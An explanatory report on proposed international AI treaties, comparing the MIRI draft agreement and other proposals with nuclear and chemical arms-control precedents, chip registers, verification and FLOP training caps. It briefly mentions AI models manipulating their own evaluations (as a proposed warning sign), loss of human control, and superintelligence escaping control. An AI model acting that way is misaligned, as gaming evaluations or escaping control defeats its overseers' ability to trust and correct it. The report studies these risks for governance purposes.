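# Precedent and novelty in proposed international AI treaties

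## What the proposed treaties contain and what counts as a precedent

In an international treaty on advanced artificial intelligence, states would accept limits on how they and the companies in their territory develop the most capable AI systems. Published proposals range from a halt that could last decades to a short list of danger signs at which every developer would slow down. Many draw on earlier treaties, especially those on nuclear and chemical weapons. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü, who once ran the organisation that inspects for chemical weapons, argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

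How far the comparison holds depends on what a treaty would have to control, and in most proposals that is computing power.

### Training, chips and FLOP

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it responds to an input. Training is the computation that sets or changes those numbers, and a training run is one such computation from start to finish. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Developers do both training and inference on AI chips, which are specialised processors such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

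The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic operation. By 2025, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a chip often used as a reference, performs about 990 trillion operations a second, so a single H100 at full speed would take roughly 320 years to complete such a run. Developers therefore use thousands of chips at once, in data centres.

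The proposals focus on hardware because it is easier to track than trained models. A trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, whereas chips are expensive physical objects. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that computing power is easier to inspect because it can be measured and only a few companies have a great deal of it. Even fewer companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines TSMC uses to do so.

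Any limit also needs verification, the methods one party uses to check that another is keeping the treaty. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) observes that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on how well each state can tell if the others are complying.

### The MIRI draft

The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, whose staff believe that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), by four MIRI researchers, contains an example agreement in fifteen articles, with a commentary and a list of precedents attached to the articles.

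Article II of the draft contains its central definition, which describes superintelligence as any AI with enough cognitive advantage over humans to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could apply that definition to a model still in training, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can reliably predict what a new system will be able to do. The draft therefore relies on things an inspector can measure. If a developer exceeds the training limits without authorisation, the parties are to assume that it was trying to build superintelligence.

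These are the fifteen articles, with the precedents that the full text and MIRI's *Summary* cite for them:

| Article | Subject | What it would do | Precedents cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Purpose | Bars parties from building superintelligence or letting anyone under their jurisdiction build it | Non-Proliferation Treaty; 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons |
| II | Definitions | Fixes terms, units and thresholds | Definition of AI from a US Senate bill |
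| III | Governing body | Creates an Executive Council, at first the US and China, and a technical body under it | IAEA Board of Governors; INF and START treaties |
| IV | Training caps | Bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP; requires approval and monitoring above 10²² | 1974 cap on nuclear test size; 1922 Washington Naval Treaty; START I |
| V | Chip consolidation | Puts every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored facility | Washington Naval Treaty; START I; Chemical Weapons Convention; IAEA |
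| VI | Chip production | Tracks new chips from the factory onward; halts production that inspectors cannot monitor | IAEA; INF Treaty |
| VII | Chip use | Checks that chips are not doing banned work; shuts down facilities that inspectors cannot verify | START I missile-test data; IAEA cameras and sensors |
| VIII | Research limits | Controls or bans research that advances toward superintelligence or undermines verification | US Atomic Energy Act of 1946; US export rules |
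| IX | Checks on research | Has each state set up or empower an agency to enforce the limits | Atomic Energy Act; a centre that gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work |
| X | Information and inspections | Protects whistleblowers; allows short-notice inspections at a party's request | Chemical Weapons Convention; nuclear arms treaties; IAEA |
| XI | Disputes | Gives a party five days to answer an inquiry; makes the Council arbiter | Chemical Weapons Convention |
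| XII | Protective actions | Permits measures from sanctions up to targeted force | Chapter VII of the UN Charter |
| XIII | Model testing | Lets the technical body test new models and adjust the caps | IAEA technical reports |
| XIV | Revision | Holds a review every three years; requires Council consensus for amendments | Non-Proliferation Treaty; Chemical Weapons Convention |
| XV | Withdrawal | Requires twelve months' notice | None in the *Summary* |

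The articles depend on one another. A cap on training would be hard to enforce unless inspectors knew where the chips were and what they were computing, which Articles V to VII address. The research limits exist because better algorithms would make the same training possible with fewer chips, perhaps in a cluster that nobody monitors.

The precedents for the articles before Article VIII are mostly treaties, but those for Article VIII, which covers research, are mostly American domestic law. A government's power over its own scientists is weaker evidence for an agreement with Beijing than a treaty with Moscow would be.

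Scher and colleagues do not present the text as ready to sign. They call the numbers guesses and expect governments to spread the contents over several agreements. Governments did this with nuclear weapons, using separate agreements to create the inspectorate, set non-proliferation rules and limit arsenals.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the September 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The later version changed who makes the decisions but kept the same training caps and 16-chip limit. The book itself described a limit of eight chips as clearly safe.

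The earlier version would set up an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-seat council and a conference in which every party has one vote. Five council seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected states. A simple majority could approve an inspection. In the November text, the council begins with just the United States and China, acts only by consensus, and gives each member a veto over the technical body. Other states may join if they can negotiate a seat.

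The smaller provisions changed in the same way. Under the earlier version, a developer planning a medium-sized training run could go ahead if the agency stayed silent for 30 days and did not ask for more time. Under the November version, American and Chinese inspectors must be physically present and approve the run in writing. The earlier agency would have kept details of declared runs confidential unless it found a violation, while its successor would pass them to the American and Chinese governments.

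Scher and colleagues justify the smaller council on the grounds that the two countries lead in AI and that two members can change the rules quickly. The smaller council also changes which precedent the proposal resembles. The earlier agency is nearly a copy of the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, even in the names of its organs. The November draft looks more like a Cold War arms treaty between two rivals, except that the rest of the world is supposed to join it.

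### Less sweeping proposals

Other authors would let AI development continue until something goes wrong or is about to. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would pause AI development when AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, find the risks unacceptable. The institutes would assess risks including loss of human control, according to *New AI safety treaty paper out*, an announcement by the Existential Risk Observatory, the group behind the proposal.

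*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that the two governments should stop trying to agree on a permanent limit on the speed of AI development and instead agree in advance on warning signs that would oblige both to slow or pause specified work. Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to chair the risk group of the international body against money laundering, proposes signs such as rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does on its own, increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, and unusual jumps in computing use. The pause would come before a model had a dangerous capability, when progress toward it was outpacing the safeguards.

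In November 2026, Craig Martin and Michael Kelly published a two-part article on the legal site Just Security. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* argues that states can constrain both the development and the deployment of frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited.

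Another recurring proposal is "an IAEA for AI". In its simplest form, this is a standing agency that receives declarations and sends inspectors, without necessarily banning anything. A fuller form would also copy the nuclear bargain, in which the leading states share civilian technology and the others promise not to pursue the dangerous kind.

A fixed cap on training has obvious precedents, since countries have accepted numerical limits on warships and nuclear weapons. A trigger is harder because the parties must agree on how dangerous a technology has become while they are still competing over it.

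### The earlier treaties

A handful of regimes turn up again and again in these proposals.

- The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970 and now with 191 parties, keeps most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons and promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks through declarations, inspections and monitoring that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. These checks are known as safeguards.
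- The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.
- The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons and has no inspectorate.
- The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles; the United States withdrew in 2019.
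- The START treaties, beginning with START I in 1991, cut American and Soviet, later Russian, long-range nuclear forces. START I held each side to 6,000 deployed warheads.
- The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and its parties have tightened the limits as the science developed.

### Four questions to ask of a precedent

It is easy to get too much out of a list like that. Scher and colleagues are careful on this point: a precedent, they write, shows that states can carry out a plan, "not that it will be effective". Even the first half of that needs care, because states may have managed something only among friends, or only with objects that are easy to see. Four questions separate the cases:

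1. Has anyone done it?
2. Did states that distrust each other do it?
3. Did they do it to a comparable object?
4. Did it work?

Most of the argument is over whether AI is comparable to the weapons covered by past treaties. A missile has one use, and satellites can often see where it is based. The same AI chip can train a prohibited model or serve a hospital, and its owner is usually a company. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American defence think tank, considers the analogy a category error because arms control counts and caps weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability for which countries compete as they do for industry. This objection applies more strongly to proposals to limit what AI can do than to limits on chips, which inspectors can count.

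Whether a treaty "worked" depends on how much failure its members can tolerate. The NPT generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea joined and left. That is a success by the ordinary standards of diplomacy. Scher and colleagues cannot accept that standard because, on their view, one superintelligence built by one defector is comparable to a mass nuclear exchange. Wagman requires only that cheating be likely enough to be detected, and its consequences serious enough, that states prefer to comply. The same historical record can therefore support her pact but fall short of what the MIRI draft needs.

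The duty to declare facilities is an easy case for testing the questions. Article V of the MIRI draft requires each state to submit a register of its chip clusters within 120 days, listing their location, type and quantity, and to update it at least every 90 days.

States have declared their weapons and related facilities under earlier treaties. The naval powers that signed the Washington Treaty in 1922 provided inventories of their capital ships. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic arms under START I. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities, and the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.

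START I is by far the best of these precedents for an agreement between parties that distrust each other. Its two parties had spent four decades preparing for war with each other, yet inspectors made hundreds of site visits in the treaty's first few years. The Washington Treaty is a weaker precedent for this because its five signatories had just fought a world war on the same side.

The largest data centres, with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, resemble missile bases in that their size and power consumption make them easy to detect. But the register would also include clusters just above 16 H100-equivalents, which would fit in a cupboard. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025 and is roughly what a well-funded university laboratory owns. These small clusters are more like civilian chemical plants, which are numerous, often private and mostly harmless, though physically much larger.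 The Chemical Weapons Convention also obliges states to declare such plants if they handle certain substances.

Declarations have worked well for the things that states declared. Inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of the 97 chemical weapons facilities, for example. But they can miss whatever a government leaves off its declaration. Through the 1980s, the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq pursued an undeclared weapons programme, the scale of which emerged only after the 1991 Gulf War. A register of chips would have the same weakness, so the MIRI draft supplements its register with short-notice inspections, whistleblowers and the parties' own spies.

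## Three views of how much is new

A chip register backed by inspections and spies applies an old arrangement to a new object. People who study the treaty proposals disagree about how much difference the new object makes. Some think most parts of an AI treaty already exist and governments mainly lack the will to use them. Others think AI differs from missiles and nerve gas in ways that make the old methods ineffective. A third, more sceptical group accepts the precedents but thinks the earlier treaties worked less well than their admirers say, so anyone who copies them will copy their faults.

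The people involved are harder to separate than the positions. Aaron Scher, who wrote the MIRI draft with three others, also co-wrote *Verification for International AI Governance*, which explains at length why compliance with AI rules is hard to check.

### The parts exist and the will is missing

On the If Anyone Builds It website, MIRI's researchers describe the provisions of their earlier treaty text as "grounded in historical precedent". They add that they are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law.

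Scher (2025) made the claim more carefully in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk he gave while the MIRI work was still in progress. He said that the things in the treaty "have been done before to some extent", or that similar things exist, but he warned against concluding that such a treaty would be normal or easy. He was answering people who think that regulating AI development is crazy. In his view, they are used to a field with almost no regulation and should compare it with other industries. For example, every American nuclear power plant has two government inspectors on site.

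Most parts of the treaty look less unusual when considered individually. The United States has restricted exports of AI hardware since 2022, and the UN Security Council has required all member states to impose sanctions on North Korea. An AI treaty would combine several measures that governments already know how to carry out.

Scher also listed ways in which the comparison fails. Private companies build most advanced AI. A nuclear power station is a different object from a nuclear bomb, whereas a more powerful AI model is both more useful and more dangerous. Nearly everyone regards nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as dangerous, but people still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

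Much more money is also at stake with AI. Scher compared the roughly $10 billion market for ozone-destroying chemicals at the time of the Montreal Protocol with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion. The first figure is the size of a market and the second is the value of one company, so they are not directly comparable. Scher put the difference between the industries at about one and a half orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold.

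The last difference on his list favours a treaty. A nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage over rivals, but a superintelligence that its makers could not control would kill them along with everyone else. No state would then have a selfish reason to want one. This argument will persuade only governments that already share MIRI's view of the danger.

Scher listed political will first among the things the plan still lacked. He also said that inspectors would struggle to find small data centres and to verify a ban on research. For the research ban, he suggested what he called a kitchen-sink approach, trying many methods and hoping that together they work. The two problems make each other worse, because a government would put its hidden researchers in a hidden data centre. Scher worried that the United States and China might each hold back some chips and a few top scientists before the inspectors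 arrived.

He also worried about what would happen once AI models do most AI research. Inspectors can keep track of human researchers, but they would then have to find out what the models were working on, which he expected to be much harder.

The most detailed support for this optimistic view comes from the history of nuclear inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines agreements that stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, agreements that limit American and Russian arsenals, and agreements that ban nuclear tests. Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford, did most of the work as a contractor with OpenAI's policy research team. He chose nuclear weapons because they have been subject to international checks for more than fifty years, under more than a dozen agreements.

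Baker first worked out how each nuclear system operated, how well it caught cheating and what its negotiators had argued about. He then listed the main obstacles a similar system for AI chips would probably face. For each one, he asked whether states had adopted a nuclear system despite an equal or greater obstacle, and whether that system had worked. If both were true, he called the obstacle manageable.

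The strongest widely used system in each family has had no known major failure. Weaker predecessors did fail, most seriously the IAEA safeguards that concentrated on declared facilities. As Baker acknowledges, this record is weaker evidence than it seems. The strongest systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. Neither Washington nor Moscow seems to have tried the worst violation available, keeping far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed. Baker's data also would not include violations that remained completely secret.

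His comparison comes down to three obstacles:

| Obstacle for chip inspections | What states accepted for nuclear weapons | What AI would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Washington and Moscow disclosed their missile bases and let inspectors count warheads under a soft cover that hid the design | Ways to check chips without exposing the data and software on them |
| Cost | States pay for IAEA inspections and put up with interruptions at their plants | Affordable checking methods, and rules that cover only the largest computations in data centres |
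| Lack of precedent and legal authority | The IAEA started with research reactors and widened its scope over decades | A limited first system that governments can expand |

Baker called his conclusion "qualified optimism", and it depends on two preparations that he described as "tall orders". Engineers must develop secure and affordable ways to check that hardware complies, without exposing its users' secrets. Governments must build a first, incomplete verification system early, with legal powers that let them close its gaps quickly if the political will appears.

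He also limited the claim to training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, and to checks that rely on mechanisms built into those chips. He noted that algorithms and data are harder to track, and he left open whether states would or should sign such a treaty. His study therefore supports the chip articles of the MIRI draft but not its limits on research.

A weakness of Baker's test is that it considers the obstacles one at a time, and their nuclear counterparts come from different treaties. An AI treaty would have to overcome all the obstacles at once.

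### AI defeats the old methods

*Verification for International AI Governance*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2025, distinguishes agreements that resemble earlier ones from those that do not. According to the paper, agreements to share AI knowledge or pool resources for a joint project would resemble those that states have made about other sensitive technologies, and states could check on each other about as well. The paper says that rules about what people may compute pose "fundamentally new challenges", and that states could not yet verify them in 2025.

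Part of the difficulty predates AI. A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but to prove that it has no secret project, it would have to account for every place where one might be. This is easier if the forbidden activity needs something scarce. If inspectors know how many chips a country has and can account for nearly all of them, a secret project can use only the rest, plus any chips the country has made in secret.

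Openness also carries risks. An inspector who visits a military base to count weapons may learn how to attack it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate partly because effective inspections could have exposed the biotechnology industry's trade secrets. How much a state loses by letting inspectors in depends on how sensitive the site is, how much they must see beyond what they came to check, and what foreign spies already know.

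AI makes both problems worse because outsiders cannot easily tell one computation from another. Until 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union verified their nuclear arms agreements without inspectors, using their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which arms controllers call national technical means. A satellite photograph of a data centre shows only its rough size, not whether the chips inside are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. A foreign government needs the cooperation of the state it is checking to find out, and that cooperation has to cover millions of chips whose designs keep changing.

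In other ways, AI is easier than the precedents. An inspector in a data centre sees the layout, racks and cables, and probably learns less of military value than one at a missile base. Computing power is also harder to hide than a cyberweapon, which someone might build on a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware.

The Oxford researchers conclude that states could verify rules on data-centre computing after about five years of serious effort, but could verify only limited rules on AI-enabled weapons. They reach this conclusion while assuming that developers will be able to spread a training run across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. They say the tools are possible but that nobody has yet built and installed them at scale. The first of Baker's preparations was still unfinished two years after he described it.

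In June 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre reached a harsher conclusion in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* They used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international institution 47% of the time, roughly ten times the rate in two-party treaties. Every clause in the database that bans concealment or protects national technical means from interference comes from a two-party treaty.

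The November version of the MIRI draft combines a two-party inspectorate with worldwide membership. Each feature has a precedent, but the combination is unusual.

Andersson Sundén and her or his co-authors then name three places where the arms control analogy fails.

Sarin has no civilian use, so an inspector only has to check whether it is present, whereas an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Chemical inspectors can still largely use procedures from 1997, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior frontier AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

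These differences matter more for some treaties than for others. Governments could solve the pay problem with a larger budget. Sarin is a convenient example, since the Chemical Weapons Convention also covers chemicals with civilian uses. If a treaty capped the size of training runs, inspectors would only have to measure each run and could avoid most judgements about danger. The speed of AI progress is harder to deal with, because a cap that is safe this year may not be safe next year.

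Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that the historical inspection regimes will be insufficient, but their alternative still draws largely on precedent. They propose a new organisation modelled on the chemical weapons inspectorate, with a monitoring network inspired by the one that detects nuclear tests.

Baker asked whether states had managed each difficulty before. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that in AI the difficulties interact, so that solving one can make another worse. He tests the idea on a modest agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain size and let each other monitor it. Both could keep developing AI without surprising each other.

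Daley takes three warnings from scholars of arms control:

1. Access that reassures one side exposes the other. To confirm the size of a run, a monitor may need to know how many chips a site has and how busy they are. That could reveal how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power.
2. Better monitoring can also be better spying. Software that detects a banned run from sparse data can use the same data to work out a laboratory's schedule. The inspected state must also worry about what future software will find in stored records.
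3. No instrument can determine how much doubt is acceptable. Governments decide that, as they did when they haggled over the number of inspections for a nuclear test ban in 1963. Opponents of a treaty can present every conceivable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it.

A government that fears spying gives inspectors less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology can therefore make it harder for the two sides to agree.

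The history of nuclear arms control gives some reason to think states can escape this loop. Baker recounts that Washington and Moscow first relied on satellites, then accepted inspections for medium-range missiles and later for long-range ones, widening access as the stakes rose. But Daley thinks AI speeds up the loop, because both the monitoring software and the training methods keep improving.

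He also sees a strategic difference. Some nuclear agreements depended partly on each side accepting that the other was about as strong and could destroy it. The winner of an AI race might keep its lead for good, and a country that expects to win has little reason to warn its rival.

Daley proposes monitoring that lets the inspected side check what information the inspectors collected and kept. He also wants independent tests of alleged ways to cheat, and joint technical trials before negotiating positions harden. He expects these measures to slow the loop without breaking it. His whole analysis assumes that both governments want some restraint, and he writes that verification cannot create that shared interest where none exists.

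### The old treaties were weaker than they look

One can also question the earlier treaties themselves, which the arguments so far have used as a standard for an AI treaty. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five arrangements to draw lessons for AI agreements. They cover nuclear safeguards, American and Russian nuclear arsenals, chemical weapons, biological weapons and exports of sensitive technology, and the paper describes a case of actual or alleged non-compliance in each. Peter Barnett later co-wrote the MIRI draft.

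A sceptic can go further and argue that the faults are part of the design. Baker calls the IAEA's safeguards "a mountain of compromises". States wanted to protect their commercial secrets and sovereignty, keep costs down and avoid changing their own laws, so they limited what inspectors could see and how suddenly they could arrive. START I let each side suspend almost the whole verification system in a crisis while it dispersed its nuclear forces. When the IAEA sought wider powers to look for secret facilities, each state had to accept them separately, which took years and left gaps. Copying these texts for AI would copy the concessions too, and the same pressures would produce new ones.

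The precedents also reflect which treaties states were willing to sign. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes the successful agreements on strategically valuable technologies as "very limited in ambition". Cold War arms control only somewhat restrained the build-up of nuclear weapons. The American and British governments considered biological weapons less useful than chemical ones, and they also had nuclear weapons. On the most pessimistic reading, states have never significantly restrained an important military technology for which they had no substitute. If AI is such a technology, the precedents cited for the MIRI draft are mostly easier cases than AI.

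But states have also repaired weak treaties. All the strongest nuclear verification systems in Baker's study grew out of weaker ones, and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme led governments to strengthen the IAEA. This history gives some support to the view that an AI treaty could survive some early failures, though Scher and colleagues fear that the first serious failure could leave no chance to repair the treaty.

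### What existing law offers

States that develop AI already have obligations under international law. An article on Just Security argues that most international rules are general or flexible enough to cover new technology. The International Court of Justice, for example, has affirmed that the ban on the use of force and the laws of war apply to every kind of weapon. The NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* summarises an argument by Jon Truby that existing principles, including due diligence, the prevention of harm across borders and the protection of life, support coordinated action before a crisis.

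Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that technology executives' warnings about AI require urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Harold Koh is a Yale law professor and former State Department official who has long worked on how international law should apply to modern technologies, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*.

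General duties of this kind could give governments a legal reason to act. But they do not limit training, require anyone to declare chips, or give inspectors a right to enter a data centre. States would have to agree on those separately.

### Where the views part

The disagreement turns on five questions:

- Can inspectors measure the thing that the treaty regulates? They can count chips and operations, but the danger lies in what a model can do. Daley points out that a reasoning model can gain abilities by computing for longer when it answers, without a new training run.
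- Can they check what the chips are doing? Baker and the Oxford researchers think so, given years of preparation. Daley doubts that anyone has shown how to do it without giving away secrets to a hostile state.
- Can governments restrict knowledge? Scher thinks they can do so at home, but he is unsure how one country would verify another's ban.
- Would anyone punish a violation? Inspectors can report cheating, but other governments have to decide what to do about it.
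- Does political will have to come first? Scher names it as the first thing missing. Baker wants governments to start building a verification system before they have the will to complete it.

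## Caps on training and the bodies that would change them

Article IV of the MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its training code and allow supervised access to its data, and either the American or the Chinese inspectors can refuse approval. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. The technical body can exempt uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

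A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the parameters of many of these models. A treaty can't recall those files, but it might stop people from improving the models much.

The limit on further training has a gap because the draft's definitions do not count successive runs on the same model together. A developer could do a dozen runs just below 10²², for a total above 10²³, without having to report any of them. Negotiators could close the gap by adding one sentence.

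### Numerical limits in earlier treaties

Scher and colleagues cite three precedents for the caps. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the displacement of warships and listed by name the ships its signatories had to scrap. START I required each side to phase out more than 4,000 warheads.

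The naval treaty and START I are the closer precedents, because they set limits below what states already had. The MIRI cap would do the same, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, exceeded it by using about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training. But the draft would let people keep using existing models that exceed the cap, whereas the naval powers had to scrap ships.

It is less clear whether these limits worked. The test ban did not enter into force until 1990, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to estimate an explosion's size from the shock waves it sent through the ground. After the 1922 naval treaty, the naval powers built fewer battleships but competed to build cruisers, which the treaty restricted much less.

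The most useful precedent may be SALT I, the 1972 agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. Both countries stayed within the limit but responded by putting more warheads on each missile, so the number of launchers no longer measured what diplomats cared about. They took 19 years to address this, by also capping warheads in START I.

### FLOP thresholds in domestic law

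No treaty has limited the FLOP used in training, but some domestic laws already set rules for models trained above a FLOP threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts any later training of the same model towards the total.

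| Training above this many FLOP | Consequence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | The developer reports the run and waits for approval | MIRI draft |
| 10²³ | Ban on further training of an existing model | MIRI draft |
| 10²⁴ | Ban on training | MIRI draft |
| 10²⁵ | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | EU AI Act |
| 10²⁶ | Published information about the model and incident reports | California SB 53 |

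The MIRI draft would ban training above a compute threshold that is a tenth of the one that triggers duties under European law and a hundredth of California's. The two laws show that legislators can write FLOP thresholds into binding rules, but they are weak precedents for a ban because a developer that crosses either threshold may continue training.

Both legislatures provided for revising their thresholds. A developer can try to persuade the European Commission that a model above the threshold does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that does. The Commission can also change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object. In California, a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

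### Why a FLOP cap weakens

Like a kiloton of explosive force, a FLOP is a fixed unit, but developers keep learning to get more capability out of each FLOP. Scher and colleagues assume, from historical data, that the number of FLOP needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. After t years, a training run of C FLOP would then do what took C × 3ᵗ FLOP at the start.

| Years after the cap is set | Original FLOP that a 10²⁴ run would now match | Cap needed to hold capability constant |
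|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² |

After three years, a training run at the legal limit would match one that needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the treaty began, which is well above the EU's threshold. After a little more than four years, a developer could use 10²² FLOP, an amount it would not have to report, to achieve what had originally taken 10²⁴.

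The caps start to weaken before anyone signs, because Scher and colleagues chose them for the training methods of mid-2025. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, by December 2026 a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what took about 4 × 10²⁴ in mid-2025. That is roughly the size of the run behind DeepSeek-R1, the model that drew wide attention to Chinese AI in early 2025.

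These calculations assume that methods keep improving at the old rate, but the draft is meant to prevent that. It would ban much of the research that makes training more efficient, and any run above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. If both rules worked perfectly, FLOP would become almost as stable a unit as kilotons. Scher and colleagues do not expect the rules to work perfectly, and they want the technical body to test models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, partly to find out how much capability a given amount of training now produces.

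Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the FLOP needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. That is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

### The evidence from 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of how well 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, predict OpenAI code they have not seen. The measure is called pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and lower values mean better predictions. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

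Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". It does the same for every token (a word or part of a word) in the test text, and the measure is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. Until February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, which means that the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year. After that, the loss fell 7.1 times as fast, by about 0.156 a year, and that probability rose by about 17% a year.

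Loss falls when a developer uses more FLOP as well as when training methods improve, and OpenAI's chart shows dates rather than FLOP. The chart therefore does not show that methods are now improving seven times as fast, or that the MIRI cap would weaken accordingly. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, and a treaty body would need that version.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation for the jump, attributing it largely to OpenAI's failure to scale up pretraining in the previous two years. Once the company fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and much more computing power within a few months. The steep line would then be a one-off catch-up. gw does not claim to have proved this, but thinks METR should have included the explanation in its report.

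The measurement is open to question. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. The post expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI admits its test text was small.

A low cap may hold up better than the threefold rate implies. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new techniques help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a technique improves efficiency by 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵. If real techniques behave similarly, gains measured in the largest runs will overstate how quickly a cap at 10²⁴ weakens.

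Pretraining accounts for only part of AI progress, however. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although its models became far more capable. Most of that progress came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four capability measures it examined, with reasoning models driving it.

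This evidence suggests that a treaty should not depend on a constant rate, though none of it provides a better estimate than threefold. As an illustration, if efficiency improved tenfold a year, an unreported run would match the original cap after two years instead of four.

### Could a treaty cap something better than FLOP?

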